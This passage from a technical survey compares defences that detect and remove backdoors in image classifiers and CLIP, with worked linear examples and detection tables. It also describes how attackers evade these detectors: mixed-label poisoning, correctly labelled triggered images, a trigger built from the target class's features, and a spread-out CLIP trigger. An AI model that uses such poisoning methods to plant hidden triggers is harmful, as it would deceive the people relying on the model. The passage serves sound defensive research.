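UNICORN's loss expresses the independence assumption: it is low when a few features from the altered image produce the target label regardless of which clean image supplies the others. Unlike FeatureRE, UNICORN does not require those few features to take the same values in every altered image.

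Wang and colleagues also tested independence directly on a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger. They kept the backdoor part of the features from triggered images and replaced the rest with features from 100 random clean images. The head still predicted the target label 95.32% of the time. This is better evidence of independence than a similarity measure, though it covers only one simple trigger. On EfficientNet-B0, removing the penalty cut the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to about 65%.

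UNICORN defines the backdoor as a direction in feature space, which could combine many features. But its search uses the mask m′, so it still assumes that the direction aligns with the feature axes. The learned transformation changes the image's coordinates but not the features'.

In its designers' tests on ResNet-18, UNICORN detected 19 of 20 models backdoored with a patch trigger, all 20 with a colour filter and 18 of 20 with WaNet, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. In the retest that also covered FeatureRE, it wrongly flagged 20 of 60 clean models, even after the testers adjusted its settings.

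### Finding the ordinary features first

A defender has clean images but no triggered ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues therefore begin with the features that clean images can reveal. Their method, BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features), first looks for a mask m that selects the ordinary features. Over the clean images, it minimises the same formula as in the earlier comparison of weak and strong backdoor signals, but without the penalty on the mask's size:

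L(B(m ⊙ a), y) − L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a), y)

BTI-DBF then fixes the mask and trains a generator G, which alters images as FeatureRE's F does, to minimise

‖m ⊙ (A(G(x)) − A(x))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (A(G(x)) − A(x))‖

while keeping G(x) within a set distance of x. The generator thus tries to preserve the ordinary features and change the rest as much as possible.

Neither formula contains a target label, so one search covers all labels. To identify the target, the defender runs the altered images through the model and takes the label it predicts most often. On CIFAR-10 the search took about 60 seconds and was more than 20 times faster than UNICORN.

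BTI-DBF also has no pattern t and no fixed limit on the size of the backdoor, so the backdoor's features can take different values in different images. This suits all-to-all attacks. When Xu, Huang and colleagues used the generator to repair models with five such attacks, the attack success rates fell from 65–92% to 1–3%. But BTI-DBF still uses a mask, so it still assumes axis alignment. It also assumes that the network can classify clean images without the backdoor's features.

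The earlier four-feature classifier shows a gap in this approach. The mask should select a₁, the cat feature, and a₂, the ordinary feature of the target class. The head doesn't use a₃, and a₄ is zero in every clean image, so their mask entries don't affect the first formula. The published algorithm starts all mask entries at zero, which would leave both features in the supposed backdoor group. The second formula then rewards raising a₃ by 5 as much as raising a₄ by the same amount, although only a₄ changes the prediction. BTI-DBF therefore relies on the backdoor's features being easier to change by a large amount than the other features the mask leaves out.

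In practice this often seems to be true at the last convolutional layer. Xu, Huang and colleagues report that BTI-DBF's images led to the true target in 98% to 100% of runs for all six attacks, including the three on which FeatureRE did little better than guessing. When they skipped the first step and let the generator change any feature, the figure fell to between 22% and 68%. For IAD, BTI-DBF found the target in 100% of runs at the last layer but only 16% at the 15th.

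The removal step retrained each model on the generator's images with the correct labels, updating the generator as the model changed. On CIFAR-10 this left attack success rates between 0.94% and 7.92%, and benign accuracy fell by about one to four percentage points. In the same tests, FeatureRE's feature flipping did better on WaNet and IAD, but it left attack success rates of 35% for BadNets, 41% for Blend and 100% for BppAttack.

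The detection figures come only from backdoored models. Some label is always the most frequent, so the procedure returns a "target" for a clean model too. Using BTI-DBF as a detector requires a further rule for when a label is frequent enough to be suspicious.

### When the mask selects everything

Xu and colleagues, who designed BAN, point out that nothing in BTI-DBF's first formula limits the size of the mask. If every entry in the mask is 1, the first term is the model's ordinary loss on clean images, which is low. In the second term, the head receives only zeros, so its loss should be close to 2.30, the loss from guessing evenly among ten labels.

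A smaller mask beats a full one only if the features it leaves out make the head's predictions worse than having no features at all. Backdoor features are unlikely to do that on clean images, where they are mostly inactive. The mask therefore tends to grow until it selects nearly every feature. In one network that Xu and colleagues measured, the mask's entries summed to 8,189 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.30.

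A full mask also disables the second step. When m is 1 everywhere, the term that rewards change disappears, and the optimal generator leaves every image unchanged.

The fix is to add a penalty on the mask's size, λ|m|, to the first formula. The table shows how many of the 20 ResNet-18 models in each row BTI-DBF flagged before and after this change.

| Models | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with size penalty |
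|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 5 | 18 |
| Blend | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet | 7 | 18 |
| IAD | 19 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 20 | 20 |

Detection of BadNets rose from 25% to 90%. It is less clear that the penalty helps the mask find the backdoor, because the earlier measurements on BadNets showed that the features the smaller mask left out were mostly ordinary ones. The penalty may help mainly by giving the generator something it is allowed to change. The repaired method still wrongly flagged six of 20 clean VGG16 models.

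The unrepaired results are also hard to reconcile with those of Xu, Huang and colleagues, who found the true target in every run for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. The two groups used different models and triggers, and probably different rules for counting a detection. Mask collapse is a real flaw in the formula, but it is uncertain how often it ruins the result.

### Disturbing the weights

BAN (Backdoors activated by Adversarial neuron Noise) looks for the backdoor by changing the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias, the constant the neuron adds, by 1 + ξ. It uses the values of δ and ξ that most increase the model's errors on clean images, with each change limited to 30% on CIFAR-10.

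Suppose the backdoor feature in the four-feature classifier is a₄ = max(0, s − 12), where s is a weighted sum from the previous layer. If s is 10 for a clean cat image and 17 for a triggered one, a₄ is 0 and 5 respectively, as before. Noise of 30% can raise s from 10 to 13 and lower the threshold from 12 to 8.4, so a₄ becomes 4.6 for the clean cat image. "Target" then scores 9.2 and "cat" scores 6. The noise has activated the backdoor even though the image has no trigger and the defender hasn't named a target label.

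The noise should spread errors over many labels in a clean network but send many of them to the target label in a backdoored one. Xu and colleagues found that this difference varied a lot from one search to the next, so they added the size-penalised mask. BAN removes the ordinary features that the mask selects, passes the rest to the head, and flags the model if the wrong predictions concentrate on one label.

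Across three architectures, BAN flagged 290 of 300 backdoored models and none of 60 clean ones. Its average accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 86.4% for the repaired BTI-DBF and 72.5% for FeatureRE. It took 56 seconds on a ResNet-18. BAN's designers obtained these results on models they trained themselves.

The same noise can help repair a model. Xu and colleagues retrained networks to give correct labels both with and without it. On ResNet-18, this reduced the success rates of five attacks to between 0.9% and 4.1% and lowered average benign accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. On a Swin Transformer, it worked less well against the Blend attack, which still succeeded 26% of the time.

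BAN relies less on feature geometry than FeatureRE does, because its noise can activate a backdoor that lies along a mixture of features. Its mask still assumes that the backdoor aligns with individual feature axes. BAN also doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so a defender has none to use for filtering suspicious inputs.

### Searching outside a class's own features

Many detectors measure how easily they can push a model towards each label and look for a label that stands out. A clean class with very distinctive features can stand out too, and a weak backdoor may not. Yang and colleagues address both problems with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which removes each class's own features from the comparison.

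They derive the idea for a linear classifier, which scores a feature vector a for class k as w_k · a. They assume that the weights w_k of an ordinary class are a sum of that class's training examples, each multiplied by a non-negative number. The training data for the target class t also includes relabelled images with the trigger, so its weights contain an extra term αb, where b is one such image and α is its multiplier. They also assume that b lies outside the span of the target's clean examples, meaning that no weighted sum of those examples equals b.

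A simple detector finds the highest score that any vector of length 1 can get for each class. The best vector points in the same direction as w_k, so that score is ‖w_k‖, the length of the weight vector. CSO allows only vectors at right angles to every clean example of the class being tested. The consequences are as follows:

1. For a non-target class, w_k is a sum of those clean examples. Every allowed vector is at right angles to all of them, so w_k · a = 0.
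2. For the target, the clean examples again contribute nothing. The triggered image has a part inside their span, which also contributes nothing, and a part outside it, b⊥ (already multiplied by α).
3. The highest score for the target is therefore ‖b⊥‖, which is greater than zero.

Three features are enough to see this. Let the first respond to cats, the second to dogs and the third to the trigger. Clean cats lie along (1, 0, 0) and clean dogs along (0, 1, 0). The attacker relabels triggered cats, with features (1, 0, 2), as dogs. Suppose the weights are

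w_cat = (6, 0, 0)

w_dog = (0, 3, 0) + 2 · (1, 0, 2) = (2, 3, 4)

The attack works because adding the trigger to a clean cat raises its "dog" score from 2 to 10, while its "cat" score stays at 6. But the simple detector gives "cat" a score of 6 and "dog" only √29, or about 5.4, so the clean class looks more suspicious than the target.

With CSO, the test for "cat" cannot use the first feature, so its score falls to 0. The test for "dog" cannot use the second. That leaves the weights (2, 0, 4) and a score of √20, or about 4.5, so the target now stands out.

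The vector with this score is about (0.45, 0, 0.89). It points towards a triggered cat, so CSO has not isolated the trigger from the cat picture containing it. A labelling mistake could also raise the score. If someone had accidentally labelled some clean cats as dogs, and this added 2 · (1, 0, 0) to the dog weights, "dog" would score 2 with no backdoor present.

The assumption about the weights is also idealized. Yang and colleagues say it holds for support vector machines and perceptrons, two standard ways to train linear classifiers, but the usual multi-class versions also subtract examples of other classes. If the cat weights were (6, −1, 0), the vector (0, −1, 0) could be at right angles to every cat's feature vector and still score 1. Real clean classes should therefore get low scores instead of exactly zero. A defender with ten images per class also knows only part of each class's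 span.

### CSO in a real network

For a deep network, CSO first learns a separate mask v_k for each class, like the target-class mask in the earlier overlap measurements. It uses the same formula as BTI-DBF's first step, but only on clean images of class k. CSO then replaces the strict right angle with a penalty on similarity:

C_k(z) = the average, over clean images x of class k, of max(0, cos(A(z), v_k ⊙ A(x)))

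Here z is the input the detector is testing, and cos is the cosine similarity. The max ensures only positive similarity counts, so the search gains nothing by making features opposite to those of the class. Without it, detection of a BadNets backdoor from one class to another fell from 96% to 70%.

CSO can be added to many detectors, and it worked best with MMBD, the wide-margin search from the earlier layer tests, which does not start from a particular image. MMBD-CSO subtracts λC_k(z) from the margin during the search, then flags the class whose final margin is abnormally large.

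The formula for v_k has no size penalty either, so this mask could collapse as well. That would do less harm here, because the mask only determines what the search avoids. If it selected everything, the search would avoid resembling the whole feature vector of a typical class member. Separate masks are still useful, since detection of the BadNets backdoor fell from 96% to 88% with a single mask for all classes.

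CSO places no mask on the backdoor itself, so the backdoor can be spread over many features, run along a mixture of them, or vary between images, as long as part of its effect lies outside the target class's own features. This brings CSO's use of "orthogonal" close to the geometric meaning. The drawback is that the defender gets only a suspicious label and one strange input from MMBD-CSO, not a trigger that works on ordinary photographs.

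### Tests with few poisoned images

Yang and colleagues again kept poisoning rates close to the minimum when they compared detectors. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, they poisoned only 50 images (0.1%), but the trigger still worked 99.92% of the time. They tested ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack, ran each detector five times on every model, and counted a detection only if the detector identified the right target. The table shows the percentage of correct results for all-to-one attacks, with the poisoning rate in brackets.

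| Detector | Clean models | BadNets (0.1%) | WaNet (5%) | IAD (5%) | Label-consistent (5%) | BppAttack (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 56 | 34 | 74 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 72 | 34 | 32 | 4 | 6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 26 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse + CSO | 70 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 4 | 18 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 90 | 76 | 30 | 0 |
| MMBD-CSO | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 76 | 36 |

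MMBD-CSO performed best overall. It detected BadNets in 92% of trials, compared with 54% for UNICORN and 72% for BTI-DBF, and it had the fewest false alarms. Neural Cleanse did nearly as well on BadNets, and better with CSO added, but it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the clean models. The study did not include FeatureRE, so FeatureRE's performance at such low poisoning rates is unknown.

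BTI-DBF's false alarms on every clean model reflect the decision rule more than the geometry. The original method has no rule for clearing a model, so Yang and colleagues flagged a model when its most frequent label exceeded an equal share, which is 10% for ten labels. The most frequent label always gets at least an equal share, so almost any model would be flagged. With a threshold of 100%, BTI-DBF cleared 40% of the clean models but found the BadNets target in only 12% of trials. They report that it cleared 68% of clean models under the equal-share rule on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. That should be nearly impossible under the rule as described, so they may have used a different threshold there.

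MMBD-CSO's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The 50 tests were five runs on the same ten clean models, so they were not independent, and the rate varied by dataset, from 4% on CIFAR-10 to 12% on TinyImageNet and 14% on traffic signs.

The last two attacks in the table are hard to detect largely because their poisoning rates are low. When Yang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10%, MMBD-CSO's detection rose from 76% to 100% for the label-consistent attack and from 36% to 88% for BppAttack.

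### Where CSO struggles

Overall, how closely triggered images resemble the target class inside the network poorly predicts whether MMBD-CSO will detect an attack. The weak result for BppAttack at 1% fits the theory, since its triggered images do resemble the target class and CSO's penalty should therefore suppress part of the backdoor. However, plain MMBD, which has no such penalty, did not detect BppAttack at all. IAD's triggered images also resemble the target class on CIFAR-10, yet MMBD-CSO detected IAD in 84% of trials. The order reversed on traffic signs and TinyImageNet, where the detection rate was 100% for BppAttack but only 36% and 28% for IAD.

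Attacks from one class to one other class are harder. On CIFAR-10, MMBD-CSO found the right target in 20% of trials for WaNet, 48% for IAD and 36% for BppAttack.

Yang and colleagues made such attacks even harder to defend against with a method they call mixed-label poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to some images of the source class and relabels them as the target class, and also adds it to images of other classes but keeps their correct labels. The network learns to change its prediction only when a source-class image contains the trigger, so the trigger's effect is no longer independent of the image's class.

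The linear example suggests why this hides the backdoor. If the network also trained on triggered ships labelled "ship", training would add the trigger's feature to both the ship and dog weights. The trigger alone would then give "dog" little or no margin over "ship", so a search for a wide margin would also have to include cat features.

An attacker who does not control training can make BadNets harder to detect by adding correctly labelled triggered images. Adding them at a rate of 0.1% barely changed the attack's success rate of 92%, but cut the share of other classes' triggered images misclassified as the target from 54% to 25%. Detection rates fell from 96% to 70% for MMBD-CSO, from 80% to 56% for UNICORN and from 94% to 48% for Neural Cleanse. At a rate of 0.3%, MMBD-CSO found the backdoor in only 46% of trials, while the attack still worked 89% of the time. On a vision transformer,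 adding 0.1% cut MMBD-CSO's detection rate from 78% to 20%.

Another test, Adaptive-Blend-2, was designed to challenge CSO's main assumption by building the trigger from the target class's own features. The target class is "dog", and the trigger is a 16 × 16 pixel picture of a dog's face. The attacker blends a different 8 × 8 piece of it into each poisoned image. At the strongest blend, the similarity between triggered images and real dog images was 0.64, close to the 0.67 between real dog images. MMBD-CSO still detected 90% of these backdoors, and all of them at blends of up to 50%.

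This result is surprisingly good, and CSO's theory does not fully explain it. Average similarity probably misses smaller differences that the search can still use. The test covers only one target and one dog's face, and the face becomes quite visible at the stronger blends.

An attacker who controls training can also make triggered features look like clean ones. The "bypassing" attack does this by training the classifier against a second network that learns to tell the two apart. MMBD detected none of the backdoors made this way, and adding CSO raised the detection rate to 40%.

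### Images and text in one space

CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, needs a different approach because it has no fixed list of labels for a defender to search. The model turns images and text into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space, and classifies a picture by finding the written label whose embedding is closest.

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) first finds a single small change that makes CLIP misclassify as many images as possible, then identifies the target as the label that gains the most predictions. In a model with "mushroom" as the target, that label's share rose by about 97 percentage points. The method then searches for a mask and pattern in the pixels, as Neural Cleanse does, aiming to move the image's embedding close to that of the target's text while keeping it fairly close to the original image's embedding. Retraining the neurons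 that reacted most to the reconstructed trigger cut the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. The success rate was still 54.33% when the first, general change was used instead of the reconstructed trigger, so the inversion step was important.

InverTune still depends on the shape of the trigger. It correctly identified "banana" as the target of BadCLIP's local patch. *GARD* (2026) kept that target but replaced the patch with a pattern spread over the whole image. The new trigger worked on 93.77% of images, but InverTune identified the target as "screen". *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) avoids guessing the target first by returning to a search over every class in a given list. For each class, it looks for one faint pattern that, when added to unrelated, unlabelled images, makes the model classify them all as that class.

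*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) changes the coordinates of the features themselves. For models made by merging several trained networks, it learns a projection that splits the feature space into a clean subspace and an adversarial one at right angles to it. The two subspaces can run along mixtures of features, so the method does not need axis alignment. It still keeps a form of constancy by encouraging the adversarial parts of different images to cluster tightly.
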